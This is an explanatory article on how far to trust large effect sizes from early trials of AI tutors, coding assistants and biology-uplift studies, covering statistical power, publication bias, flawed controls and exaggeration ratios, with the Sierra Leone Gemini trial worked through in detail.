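# How Much to Trust Large Effect Sizes from Early Trials of AI Assistance

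## Effect sizes, trials and why first results tend to be large

An effect size is the difference in an outcome between people with AI help and people without it. The outcome may be marks in a mathematics test, minutes spent on a programming task, or the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure. Since 2022, researchers have estimated effect sizes in trials of AI tutors, coding assistants and chatbots that help with biology. Economists have used the results in growth forecasts, and AI developers have used them to judge how dangerous a model might be. Many of the early estimates were large.

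The evidence is mixed. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reported that eight weeks of lessons with an AI tutor gave pupils in Sierra Leone the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.7 extra years of progress, but the range of uncertainty extends almost to zero. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that programmers finished a set task in 55.8% less time with GitHub's Copilot, a tool that suggests code. However, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that experienced developers took 19% longer with the tools of early 2025. In biology, the benefit of AI assistance is usually called uplift, meaning the gain over what people can do with other resources such as the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models made novices 4.16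 times more accurate on computer-based tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 5.2% of novices with models completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

### Measuring an effect and its uncertainty

A randomized trial uses chance to decide which people, classes or tasks get AI, so the groups should not differ systematically in any other way. Peng and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned 45 freelance programmers to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it.

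Random assignment most directly gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of giving people the tool whether or not they use it. In Sierra Leone, this was 0.258 standard deviations (SD, explained below) across all pupils in the AI classrooms. Google and Fab AI report 0.380 SD for the 69% who reached the requested 12 hours of use. That is roughly 0.258 divided by 0.69, which assumes that the other pupils gained nothing. They also estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, or about 0.19 SD for 12 hours, so the 0.380 figure depends heavily on that assumption.

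The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between a trial's estimate and the true effect. Many papers print only a 95% confidence interval, but dividing the interval's width by 3.92 gives the standard error (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewing medical trials). For a ratio, the calculation uses the natural logarithms of the interval's two ends. The Sierra Leone interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the standard error is about 0.118. It is this large, despite the trial's 1,763 pupils, because the researchers assigned 48 classrooms rather than individual pupils, and classmates share a teacher. Assigning the same number of pupils individually would have reduced it to about 0.05.

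According to the textbook appendix *Fundamental Statistics*, if researchers repeated a study endlessly and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect, provided that their assumptions held. This does not mean that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect, though people often read it that way. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from no effect. The Sierra Leone estimate lies 2.19 standard errors away. If the tutor had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, which the report gives as a p-value of 0.029.

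Power is the probability that a trial finds a significant result if the true effect is a given size. A trial with a standard error of 0.118 has 80% power if the true effect is 0.33 SD, but only about 14% if it is 0.10 SD. Low power is common. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) estimated a median power of 13% across 23,747 medical trials, most of which aimed for 80% or 90%. They attribute the shortfall mainly to treatments that worked less well than the planners had hoped, not to bad planning.

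A low-powered trial that finds no significant effect has not shown that there is no effect. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI models succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 without, a ratio of 0.79. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. Hong and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large harm or a large benefit.

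Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive or significant results more readily than others. Ganong, Garg and Kasy (2026), in *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation*, estimated that in four areas of economics an insignificant result was only 5% to 28% as likely to be published as a significant positive one. Heterogeneity is real variation in effects between studies, beyond what chance would produce. The tutor in Sierra Leone had a larger effect on pupils who were stronger in mathematics, so a trial in stronger schools would probably have a larger true effect even if everything else stayed the same. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend showing this variation with a prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall. If true effects average 0.3 SD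 and vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.2, that range is about −0.1 to 0.7, even if the average is known precisely.

### Converting between units

An SD effect, written in papers as *d* or *g*, is the difference between group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.258 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The "1.2 to 1.7 years" figure is the same effect converted using a benchmark of about 0.15 to 0.21 SD per typical school year in low- and middle-income countries. The same gain would convert into fewer years where pupils learn more in a year.

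An effect size in SD units depends on the spread of marks as much as on the gain. If a tutor adds 5 marks, the effect is 0.5 SD in a class whose marks have a standard deviation of 10, but the same gain is 0.25 SD in a mixed population where the standard deviation is 20. Higgins and colleagues warn of this problem when reviewers combine early trials with later ones that admit a wider range of people.

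Time savings are also easy to confuse with productivity gains. Peng and colleagues measured an average of 71.17 minutes with Copilot and 160.89 without. That is 55.8% less time, which means working about 2.3 times as fast, or finishing 126% more tasks per hour. The paper's discussion, however, treats the result as a 55.8% increase in productivity. Converting time to speed also widens the uncertainty, because an interval of 21% to 89% less time becomes 1.3 to 9 times as fast. Similarly, taking 19% longer means completing about 16% fewer tasks per hour, since 1 divided by 1.19 is 0.84.

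Three measures are common for outcomes that people either achieve or do not. The risk ratio divides one group's success rate by the other's, and the risk difference subtracts them. The odds ratio divides one group's odds, the number of successes for each failure, by the other's. Zhang and colleagues report "4.16 times more accurate" with an odds-ratio interval, and the figure matches their adjusted accuracies (about 5% without models and over 17% with them) only if it is an odds ratio. The risk ratio is closer to 3.5, and the risk difference is about 12 or 13 percentage points. The table applies the same odds ratio to three control groups.

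| Success without AI | Success with AI (odds ratio 4.16) | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 3 points |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 points |

The risk ratio can be largest where AI adds the fewest successes, because when hardly anyone in the control group succeeds, a few extra successes multiply the rate several times. If two thirds of the control group succeed, the ratio cannot exceed 1.5, even if everyone with AI succeeds. A ratio therefore means little without the control group's rate. Which measure matters depends on the decision. An employer cares about the number of extra tasks done, while someone worried about a rare catastrophe may have good reason to care that the rate quadrupled from 1% to 4%.

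### Why first estimates often exceed later ones

Medicine has the longest record of early results that later shrank. A Mayo Clinic team compared 930 trials across 70 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others) and found that the first or second trial of a treatment reported an effect 2.67 times as large as later trials did. *Influence of trial sample size on treatment effect estimates* also found that effects were on average 48% larger in trials with fewer than 50 patients than in trials with 1,000 or more. According to a study in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by Medical Xpress (2012), very large effects are common in single trials but rarely survive once substantial evidence accumulates. Coding research looks similar so far. Every extension of the Copilot experiment to a broader population has produced a smaller effect, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). These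 findings don't establish how much to discount the results of AI trials, whose subject changes much faster than a drug does, but there are at least six separate reasons to expect the effects to shrink.

The most mechanical reason first results tend to be large is chance combined with a filter for significance. With a standard error of 0.118, an estimate has to exceed 0.23 SD to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.10, every significant positive result is more than twice the true size, even if the researchers are honest. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls this the winner's curse, and van Zwet and colleagues estimate that a just-significant medical result typically overstates the effect by a factor of about 1.7.

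Unpublished null results also inflate effect sizes, but across the literature rather than within any one trial. A reader who averages the available studies tends to overestimate the effect, because studies that found larger effects by chance are more likely to be published. After Ganong and colleagues corrected for this in the four areas of economics they studied, the mean effect was between 12% and 21% of the simple average. Their correction assumes, among other things, that true effects do not vary systematically with the precision of the studies.

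First results can also be large because researchers want short tasks that they can score exactly, and such tasks tend to suit the tool. Peng and colleagues asked participants to write a toy web server, a routine piece of code with ready-made tests, and paid them between $20 and $160 depending on speed. They acknowledged that the result might not carry over to large collaborative projects.

A weak control group also enlarges the measured effect. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key published paper on one of the eight biology benchmarks. On that benchmark, novices without models scored 0.582 and those with models scored 0.534, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suspect that having the paper spared participants the searching they would otherwise have needed a model for, but an omission in the instructions to participants makes the comparison harder to interpret.

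Volunteers may be more enthusiastic about the tool than the people who will use it later. The Copilot study's job advertisement named the product, and 95 of the 166 programmers who received an offer accepted. Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, so those who expect it to help may try harder or report more confidence.

Finally, early trials tend to be closely supervised. In Sierra Leone, the researchers trained teachers for five to six hours and supplied the devices, and 69% of pupils reached the target. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary take-up of new tools is often around 5%. If only pupils who reach the target benefit, the average gain at 5% take-up would be about 0.02 SD, too small for most trials to detect.

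These causes call for different responses. The significance filter and missing studies inflate an estimate even for the people and tasks behind it, so repeating the same trial with ten thousand participants would give a smaller effect. The remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling the estimate towards what earlier evidence suggests, by more when the estimate is imprecise. An estimate from an easy task or a closely supervised classroom may instead be accurate for its setting and mislead only when applied elsewhere. A larger trial in the same setting would not change it, and no statistical correction to the original trial can show what would happen in an ordinary school or a mature codebase. Finding that out requires a trial there or studies of similar settings.

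The recorded declines mostly mix error with real differences in effect. Large medical trials differ from small ones in their patients and standard of care as well as their precision, so part of that 48% may be error and part may be real. The same is true of the fall in coding estimates after 2023.

### Why an estimate can be too low

Early AI trials can also understate later effects, and some of the forces behind this are stronger than in medicine. The most obvious is that models improve while a trial is under way or waiting for publication. In Sierra Leone, the tutor switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the trial. Among developers who took part in METR's early-2025 study and came back later that year, the estimated effect of AI on task time moved from a 19% increase to an 18% decrease. The later interval runs from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase, so it includes no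 effect.

People also need time to learn what a tool can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model alone scored 0.492 on a test of molecular biology methods, while novices with access to models scored 0.253, so the novices left much of the available help unused. The effect measured in a trial of first-time users depends partly on their inexperience, and practice can raise it without any change in the model.

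The winner's curse can lead to a disappointing second trial. *A Practical Guide* gives the example of a drug whose first trial suggests that it cuts the rate of bad outcomes by 35%, when the true reduction is 8%. Researchers use the first estimate to plan a follow-up with 500 patients, which is far too small to detect the true effect. Readers then conclude that the drug does not work, when in fact the first trial overestimated how well it works.

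Enthusiasm for AI inflates the measured effect in some trials but can shrink it in others once people depend on the tool. In METR's second study, which began in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. If AI halves the time for one task in three and does nothing for the rest, and developers submit only the rest, the trial will find no effect, however precise its estimate. METR therefore regards its later figures as a likely lower bound on the speedup and has begun to redesign the study.

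## First checks on a single trial

Some faults make a trial's estimate too large, and a reader who spots them can discount it. Discounting doesn't help if the trial measured something other than what the reader wants to know. Sometimes the estimate is sound but applies to fewer people or situations than the headline suggests. The six checks below need little or no statistics. The first takes a few minutes and can make the rest unnecessary.

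### Does the study still stand?

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described what looked like an unusually strong trial. A large American company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed new materials, randomly choosing which teams got it first. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the number of product prototypes containing the new materials rose by 17%. The output of the best scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little.

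Economists and journalists welcomed the results. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who had advised Toner-Rodgers, called the work "fantastic", and his MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored", according to the newsletter article *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* in The BS Detector. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the paper.

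On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's paper, and it asked the preprint site arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor, who had reported their concerns to MIT, added that nobody should rely on the findings. They said they were speaking publicly because the paper was influencing projections of AI's effect on science. The Wall Street Journal later wrote in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire study.

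A careful reader of the paper alone would have found little wrong. It described random assignment, a large sample, well-balanced groups and outcomes, such as patent filings, that do not depend on a researcher's own test. Discounting the effect from 44% to 20% would not have helped, because the reader would still be treating the result as evidence. A study that fails this check is uninterpretable and should get no weight, either as evidence that such tools work or as evidence that they fail. Any forecast or review that relied on it needs recalculating without it.

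Readers can run the check by searching for the title together with "retracted" or "withdrawn" and opening the current page at the journal or preprint site, since a copy saved in 2024 has no warning. A clean result is less reassuring for a new paper, because doubts about it may not be public yet. Toner-Rodgers's mentors began to doubt him within weeks of a newspaper profile in December 2024, according to a Journal article quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2025), but MIT made no public statement until the following May. When a striking result rests on confidential company data, readers have only the author's word for it until someone else finds something similar.

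### Did the researchers register the headline outcome?

Registering a trial means publicly filing a dated plan, before the results are in, that specifies the main outcome and the intended analysis. This matters because most trials measure many outcomes. If a tool has no effect and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With twenty outcomes, it is about 40%. Outcomes in real trials are usually related, which lowers these figures, but researchers can also choose among subgroups, dates and scoring methods, which raises them.

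Even within a single test, the choice of questions can change the effect size. Gilbert and Soland report in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026) that Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 15 education trials question by question, and that in one trial, dropping a single question cut the effect by 40%.

Hong and colleagues registered completion of the full set of tasks as the main outcome of their laboratory biology trial, and novices with AI models did no better on it than novices without them. The novices with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Without the registration, the researchers could have pooled the tasks afterwards and reported a benefit as their main result.

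The registration number is usually in the acknowledgements or the methods. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), for example, gives one for a two-year trial of an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The number shows only that a plan exists, so the reader still has to open the entry and compare its date, main outcome and sample size with the paper's.

An unregistered or switched outcome tends to inflate the headline effect size. How much depends on how many alternatives the researchers tried, which readers rarely know. If the paper also reports the result for the registered outcome, that result is the better one to use. A missing registration is less worrying when the trial had one obvious outcome, such as the time taken to finish a set task.

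### Did the control group get the same teaching, time and attention?

If a class that solves problems with ChatGPT's help learns more than a class that gets no help, the cause may be ChatGPT, or it may be that any help would have worked. Two meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education pooled many comparisons of this kind. Deng and colleagues (2025) put the average effect at 0.70 SD. Wang and Fan (2025) put it at 0.87, but the publisher has since retracted their paper.

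Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, re-examined the studies behind both. They checked whether the two groups in each comparison had the same kind of teaching, the same practice at what the final test measured, and the same learning time. They were lenient about teaching. If ChatGPT gave one group feedback, any form of feedback for the other group counted as a match.

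| Result of the audit | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons examined | 63 | 46 |
| Matched on all three features | 6 (10%) | 3 (7%) |
| Differed on at least one | 20 (32%) | 17 (37%) |
| Too little information to tell | 37 (59%) | 26 (57%) |

The share of fair comparisons therefore depends on how a reader treats missing information. If every unclear case was well matched, the shares rise to 68% and 63%. The two columns are not independent confirmations, because they overlap heavily, with 31 articles appearing in both meta-analyses.

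Where the teaching differed, the difference favoured ChatGPT in 18 of 19 comparisons in the first set and 16 of 17 in the second, which suggests an upward bias. In Deng and colleagues' set, 27 comparisons found significantly more learning with ChatGPT on a test taken without it. Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the comparison was like with like in only one of these. They could not confirm it in any of the nine comparisons that found no difference either, so the audit does not show that poor matching produced the positive results. The audit does not supply a corrected estimate, but it does show that the pooled averages are weak evidence of what ChatGPT itself adds.

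Some readers don't need that answer. A school choosing between its current lessons and a package of software, feedback and extra exercises wants to know whether the package works, and its current lessons are the right control group for that. Lawson and colleagues accept such comparisons as long as researchers attribute the effect to the whole package and not to the AI alone. They also concede that requiring equal time can hide a real advantage if pupils with AI learn the same material faster.

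The Tennessee trial shows how much it can matter whether a gain comes from the AI or from the rest of the package. Oreopoulos and Low compared pupils who used Khan Academy's online exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with pupils who had the usual remedial lessons. The first group gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD more over a school year. But non-randomized studies, which are less secure evidence than the trial, suggest a similar return from the same number of hours on Khan Academy without the tutor. A school could therefore reasonably buy the package while doubting that the AI contributed much.

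A control group that got less help or practice than the AI group usually inflates the estimate of what AI adds. If the paper does not describe what the control group did, readers cannot interpret the estimate. For a reader judging the whole package, meaning AI plus any extra help or practice, an unmatched control group only limits the result to schools whose usual teaching resembles what that group received.

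### Was AI still available when the outcome was measured?

A pupil who answers more questions correctly with a chatbot open may have learned more, or may just have had help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. One group practised without AI, a second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints without giving the answers. Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades.

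During practice, pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more problems correctly than the control group, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. All of them then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT Tutor's restrictions largely removed this harm. Despite their large gains in practice, then, pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well on the exam as they would have without it.

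If the trial had stopped after the practice sessions, both tutors would have looked like large successes. Correcting for exaggeration could not have fixed the conclusion about GPT Base, because shrinkage pulls the 48% gain towards zero but does not turn it into a loss. The 17% loss is a fraction of the control group's average mark, not an effect in standard deviations, so it cannot be compared directly with the estimates for other tutors.

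Most pupils with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The harm could therefore have come from copying instead of practising, from learning wrong methods, or from both. The cause matters when applying the result today because current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should reduce any harm from wrong answers. Copying would remain a problem, and more reliable answers might make it more tempting.

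This fault is fairly common in published research. Lawson and colleagues found that pupils in the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test in 7 of 63 comparisons in one meta-analysis and 8 of 46 in the other. In a translation experiment by Moneus and Al-Wasy (2024), for instance, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other by hand.

An estimate from a test taken with AI assistance is uninterpretable as a measure of learning, because even its sign may be wrong. For a claim about work, assisted performance is often the right outcome to measure. Programmers who use Copilot in a trial will also have it at work, so the only limitation is that the result doesn't show what they could do without it. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take the lower exam scores in Turkey as evidence that AI makes people less productive while they are using it. Bastani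 and colleagues are concerned with the longer run, in which people need skills of their own to notice when an AI system is wrong.

### Who wrote the test?

Researchers often write their own tests for a trial, and these tend to show larger effects than independent ones. Cheung and Slavin (2016) examined 645 studies of school programmes in reading, mathematics and science. According to the abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests, in small studies as in large ones, and in published papers as in unpublished documents.

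In HuffPost's *Experiments*, Slavin reported that effects averaged 0.38 SD in studies with 100 or fewer pupils and 0.11 in those with at least 3,000. In *Lessons Learned from Large-Scale Randomized Experiments*, Slavin and Cheung (2017) report that design also mattered, with an average of 0.12 SD for large randomized trials and 0.32 for small quasi-experiments, which compare groups formed without random assignment. They suggest judging a result against others from the same type of study, so 0.20 SD is impressive in a large randomized trial but modest in a small quasi-experiment.

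The gap between tests exists mainly because a researcher's test often covers what only one group has studied. A vocabulary programme may teach 50 particular words and then test those words. Pupils who have practised on a computer may also be tested on one, while the control group is seeing the format for the first time. Even a perfectly reliable test, one that gives the same pupil the same mark twice, can be unfair in this way.

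Estimates of the gap vary a good deal. An analysis by Marta Pellegrini, which Slavin described in HuffPost, found averages of 0.52 SD on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 on independent tests. Slavin also reported gaps of 0.45 to 0.48 SD when the same studies used both kinds of test, which makes it hard to argue that researchers who write their own tests simply have better programmes. Halpin's research summary describes one programme that produced 0.30 SD on a researcher's test and 0.05 on an independent one. However, Gilbert and Soland's newer analysis of 54 effects from 32 randomized trials put the average gap at only 0.14 SD. Many of their trials had more than a thousand participants, which may partly explain the smaller gap, since small trials combine several sources of inflation.

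That range is too wide to justify subtracting a standard amount from an estimate. Halving an estimate once because the trial was small and again because the researchers wrote the test would partly correct for the same bias twice, since small studies use researcher-written tests more often. If the paper also reports an independent test, that result is the safer estimate of the effect on general attainment.

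Independent tests can also miss real learning. If an AI tutor teaches fractions for three weeks and the state exam has only two questions on fractions, even an excellent tutor will barely change the total score. A researcher's own test may measure the gain in fractions correctly if both groups studied fractions equally and the test is fair to both, but the result applies only to fractions. A researcher-made test overstates the effect if it favours material that only the AI group studied, or if readers treat it as a measure of general ability.

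It also matters who ran the trial. Wolf and colleagues (2020) found substantially larger effects when a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned the evaluation, and evidence that the difference was not simply due to better programmes. Google's trial in Sierra Leone tested its own tutor, though this alone does not show that its estimate is wrong. Participants' ratings of their own progress need even more caution. The software developers in METR's early-2025 study believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

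### Does the headline cover everyone assigned the tool?

Many people who receive educational software hardly use it, and researchers sometimes report results only for those who used it most. Oreopoulos and Low explain that the strongest results for learning platforms often come from a small, self-selected group of heavy users, a pattern that Holt (2024) called the "5 percent problem".

Heavy users differ from other pupils in ways that have nothing to do with the software. Suppose a program has no effect, and the 5% of pupils who use it most are diligent enough to score 0.4 SD above average anyway. Comparing them with the whole control group would give an effect of 0.4 SD, all of it spurious. If the program added 0.3 SD for those pupils and nothing for anyone else, the same comparison would give 0.7 SD, but the average gain across everyone who received the program would be 0.015 SD.

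Adjusting for earlier marks removes some of this bias, but two pupils with the same marks may still differ in motivation or in help from their parents. Slavin and Cheung point out that an analysis limited to people who received a treatment is no longer randomized. They expect its result to be close to the result for everyone when few participants drop out, but that hardly applies to software that only one pupil in twenty uses as intended.

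A safer way to estimate the benefit to participants is to scale up the effect on everyone assigned, as Google and Fab AI did in Sierra Leone. In Tennessee, the effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD is an average over all pupils assigned to the program, including those who left the remedial sessions once their marks improved. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation in the trial's second year had an effect of 0.14 SD. Even that estimate doesn't measure the effect of heavy AI use, because the median pupil sent the tutor no messages on two thirds of practice days.

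A district buying software for every pupil should use the effect on everyone assigned. A teacher who can make sure that a class takes part may reasonably look at the larger figure, which applies to fewer pupils but still rests on random assignment. A direct comparison of heavy users with everyone else is biased upwards, and a reader cannot work out by how much if the paper omits both the share of heavy users and the result for the full group. The average for everyone can mislead in the other direction, because if hardly anyone opened the program, the effect can be near zero even if the program helps the pupils who use it.

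## How much a small significant trial exaggerates

A trial can pass every check in the previous section and still overstate its effect, because chance moves every estimate up or down and readers hear most about the ones it moved up. Google and Fab AI's trial in Sierra Leone is a useful example. The researchers registered it, paid an outside organisation to write the test, and published enough detail to calculate how much a result like theirs tends to exaggerate.

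### How the significance filter works

Call the true effect β, the trial's estimate *b* and the standard error *s*. The estimate is the true effect plus noise:

b = β + noise

The noise follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of *s*. It cancels out over many repeats of the same trial, so the average estimate equals the true effect, but only if the average includes the repeats with disappointing results.

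Now suppose that readers see only the significant results. With the Sierra Leone trial's standard error of 0.118 SD, a positive estimate must exceed 0.231 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, chance must add at least 0.131 SD to reach that threshold, which would happen in about 13% of repeated trials. The estimates from those trials would average 0.29 SD, nearly three times the true effect. The insignificant estimates would average 0.07 SD, so a reader who saw only those would underestimate the tutor's effect.

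Low power also makes the confidence intervals of significant results less reliable. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that when power is 50% or less, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. With the Sierra Leone standard error, they contain it about 80% of the time if the true effect is 0.10, and about 53% of the time if it is 0.05.

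Like journals, readers filter results when they pay attention only to promising findings, as van Zwet and Cator point out. They also plotted more than a million results from the medical database Medline and found a striking shortage of estimates within two standard errors of zero.

### The exaggeration ratio

The usual measure of this problem is the exaggeration ratio, from Gelman and Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). To calculate it, the reader assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the trial with the same design, and keeps only the statistically significant estimates. The ratio is the average absolute value of those estimates divided by the assumed true effect. The same exercise gives the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

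If the noise follows a bell curve, the ratio depends only on how many standard errors the true effect is from zero. Call that number *k*, so k = β/s. Then:

power = [1 − Φ(1.96 − k)] + [1 − Φ(1.96 + k)]

exaggeration ratio = 1 + [φ(1.96 − k) + φ(1.96 + k) − 2k(1 − Φ(1.96 + k))] / (k × power)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula is a rearrangement of a result in van Zwet and Cator's appendix. Lu, Qiu and Deng also derived an exact expression in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*. For a true effect of 0.10 in Sierra Leone, *k* is 0.85 and power is 0.135. The long bracket comes to 0.218, so the ratio is 1 + 0.218/(0.85 × 0.135), or about 2.9.

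The exaggeration ratio always falls as power rises. According to Gelman and Carlin, it is only 1.12 at 80% power, and exaggeration becomes serious when power falls to about 50%. Significant results with the wrong sign become common only when power drops below about 10%.

A study with a large sample can still have low power if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people. It reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on births had found that most factors shift the share of girls by about 1 point or less. If the true difference was 1 point, a significant result from this study would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

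In that example, the assumed effect came from decades of research on births. Someone judging a new AI tool has much less evidence, and critics consider this the method's weak point. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) argues that an estimate exaggerates only relative to a value the reader already has good evidence for. Even Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, says he would not typically use these tools himself because he would rather not summarise results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the original paper recommends the calculation after a study as well as before it.

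The critics are right that the ratio cannot correct an estimate. Dividing the Sierra Leone result by 2.9 gives 0.09 SD, but the 2.9 came from assuming a true effect of 0.10. The ratio is also an average over imaginary repeats of the trial. If the true effect is 0.10, the estimate of 0.258 is 2.6 times the true effect, and if the true effect is 0.25, the estimate is almost exactly right. The ratio is useful as a warning that a design produces large estimates even when the effect is small. *Intro To retrodesign*, a guide to free software for these calculations, suggests trying a wide range of true effects when nobody knows which is plausible.

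### The Sierra Leone trial

Google and Fab AI ran the trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District between October and December 2025. Within each school and grade, they randomly chose about half of the mathematics classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and gives hints instead of supplying answers. The 24 chosen classrooms were to use it in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The other 24 classrooms continued with ordinary lessons. All the teachers had the same training, and many taught both kinds of class.

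The main analysis included the 1,423 pupils who took both tests, out of 1,763 who took at least one. In Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) described the gain of 0.258 SD as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks and gave no interval. By the same conversion, the 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.488 SD runs from about 0.1 to 3.3 years.

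The paper's table lists a standard error of 0.115. The width of the interval gives a slightly larger figure, 0.118, probably because the interval allows for the small number of classrooms. The difference hardly matters, and the next table uses 0.118 to show what significant results from this design would look like for a range of true effects.

| True effect (SD) | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
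|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 0.28 | 5.6 |
| 0.10 | 14% | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 0.15 | 25% | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| 0.33 | 80% | 0.37 | 1.1 |

As the true effect rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in the first four rows, the average significant estimate in the third column rises only from 0.28 to 0.31. A significant result of about 0.3 from a trial like this is therefore a poor guide to how well the tutor works.

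Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) had planned for a more precise trial. In its public registry entry, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, they expected 80% power to detect an effect of 0.257 SD. The result was almost the same number, but this is a coincidence and does not make the result more credible. Their assumptions about class size and how much classrooms differ imply a standard error of about 0.092. The actual standard error was roughly a quarter larger, so a true effect of 0.257 SD had about a 59% chance of reaching significance.

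The significance of the result also depends on adjusting for earlier marks. The AI classrooms started about 0.17 SD behind in mathematics. Comparing only the final scores gives an effect of 0.216 (standard error 0.137), which is not significant. Adjusting for baseline mathematics and reading scores gives the headline 0.258, and comparing each group's gains gives 0.317. Adjustment is standard practice and is sensible when one group starts behind, and all three estimates are positive. However, the registry entry does not make the analysis plan public, so outsiders cannot use it to confirm that the adjusted figure was planned as the headline result.

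Grade 7 pupils with the tutor scored about 0.08 SD lower than those without it, while grade 8 pupils with the tutor scored about 0.35 SD higher. The grade 7 figure deserves little confidence because it comes from only 16 classrooms, but the larger grade 8 figure also deserves little confidence. Quoting only the grade 8 result would select for a large effect a second time.

These calculations describe what a trial of this design can report, and they do not show that this result is wrong. The trial also has protections that many others lack. Khawar and colleagues registered mathematics achievement as the only primary outcome on 18 September 2025, more than two weeks before the lessons began. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used the tutor. Half of the questions covered the term's curriculum and half covered broader or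 earlier material, so the test did not simply reward practice on a few topics. Google and Fab AI also disclose where they departed from their plan, such as dropping an analysis of five separate areas of mathematics because the test had too few questions on each.

An estimate close to 0.258 is about 11 times as likely if the true effect is 0.25 as if the tutor has no effect, but only about 2.4 times as likely as if the true effect is 0.10. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the tutor helped, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

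### Shrinking the estimate

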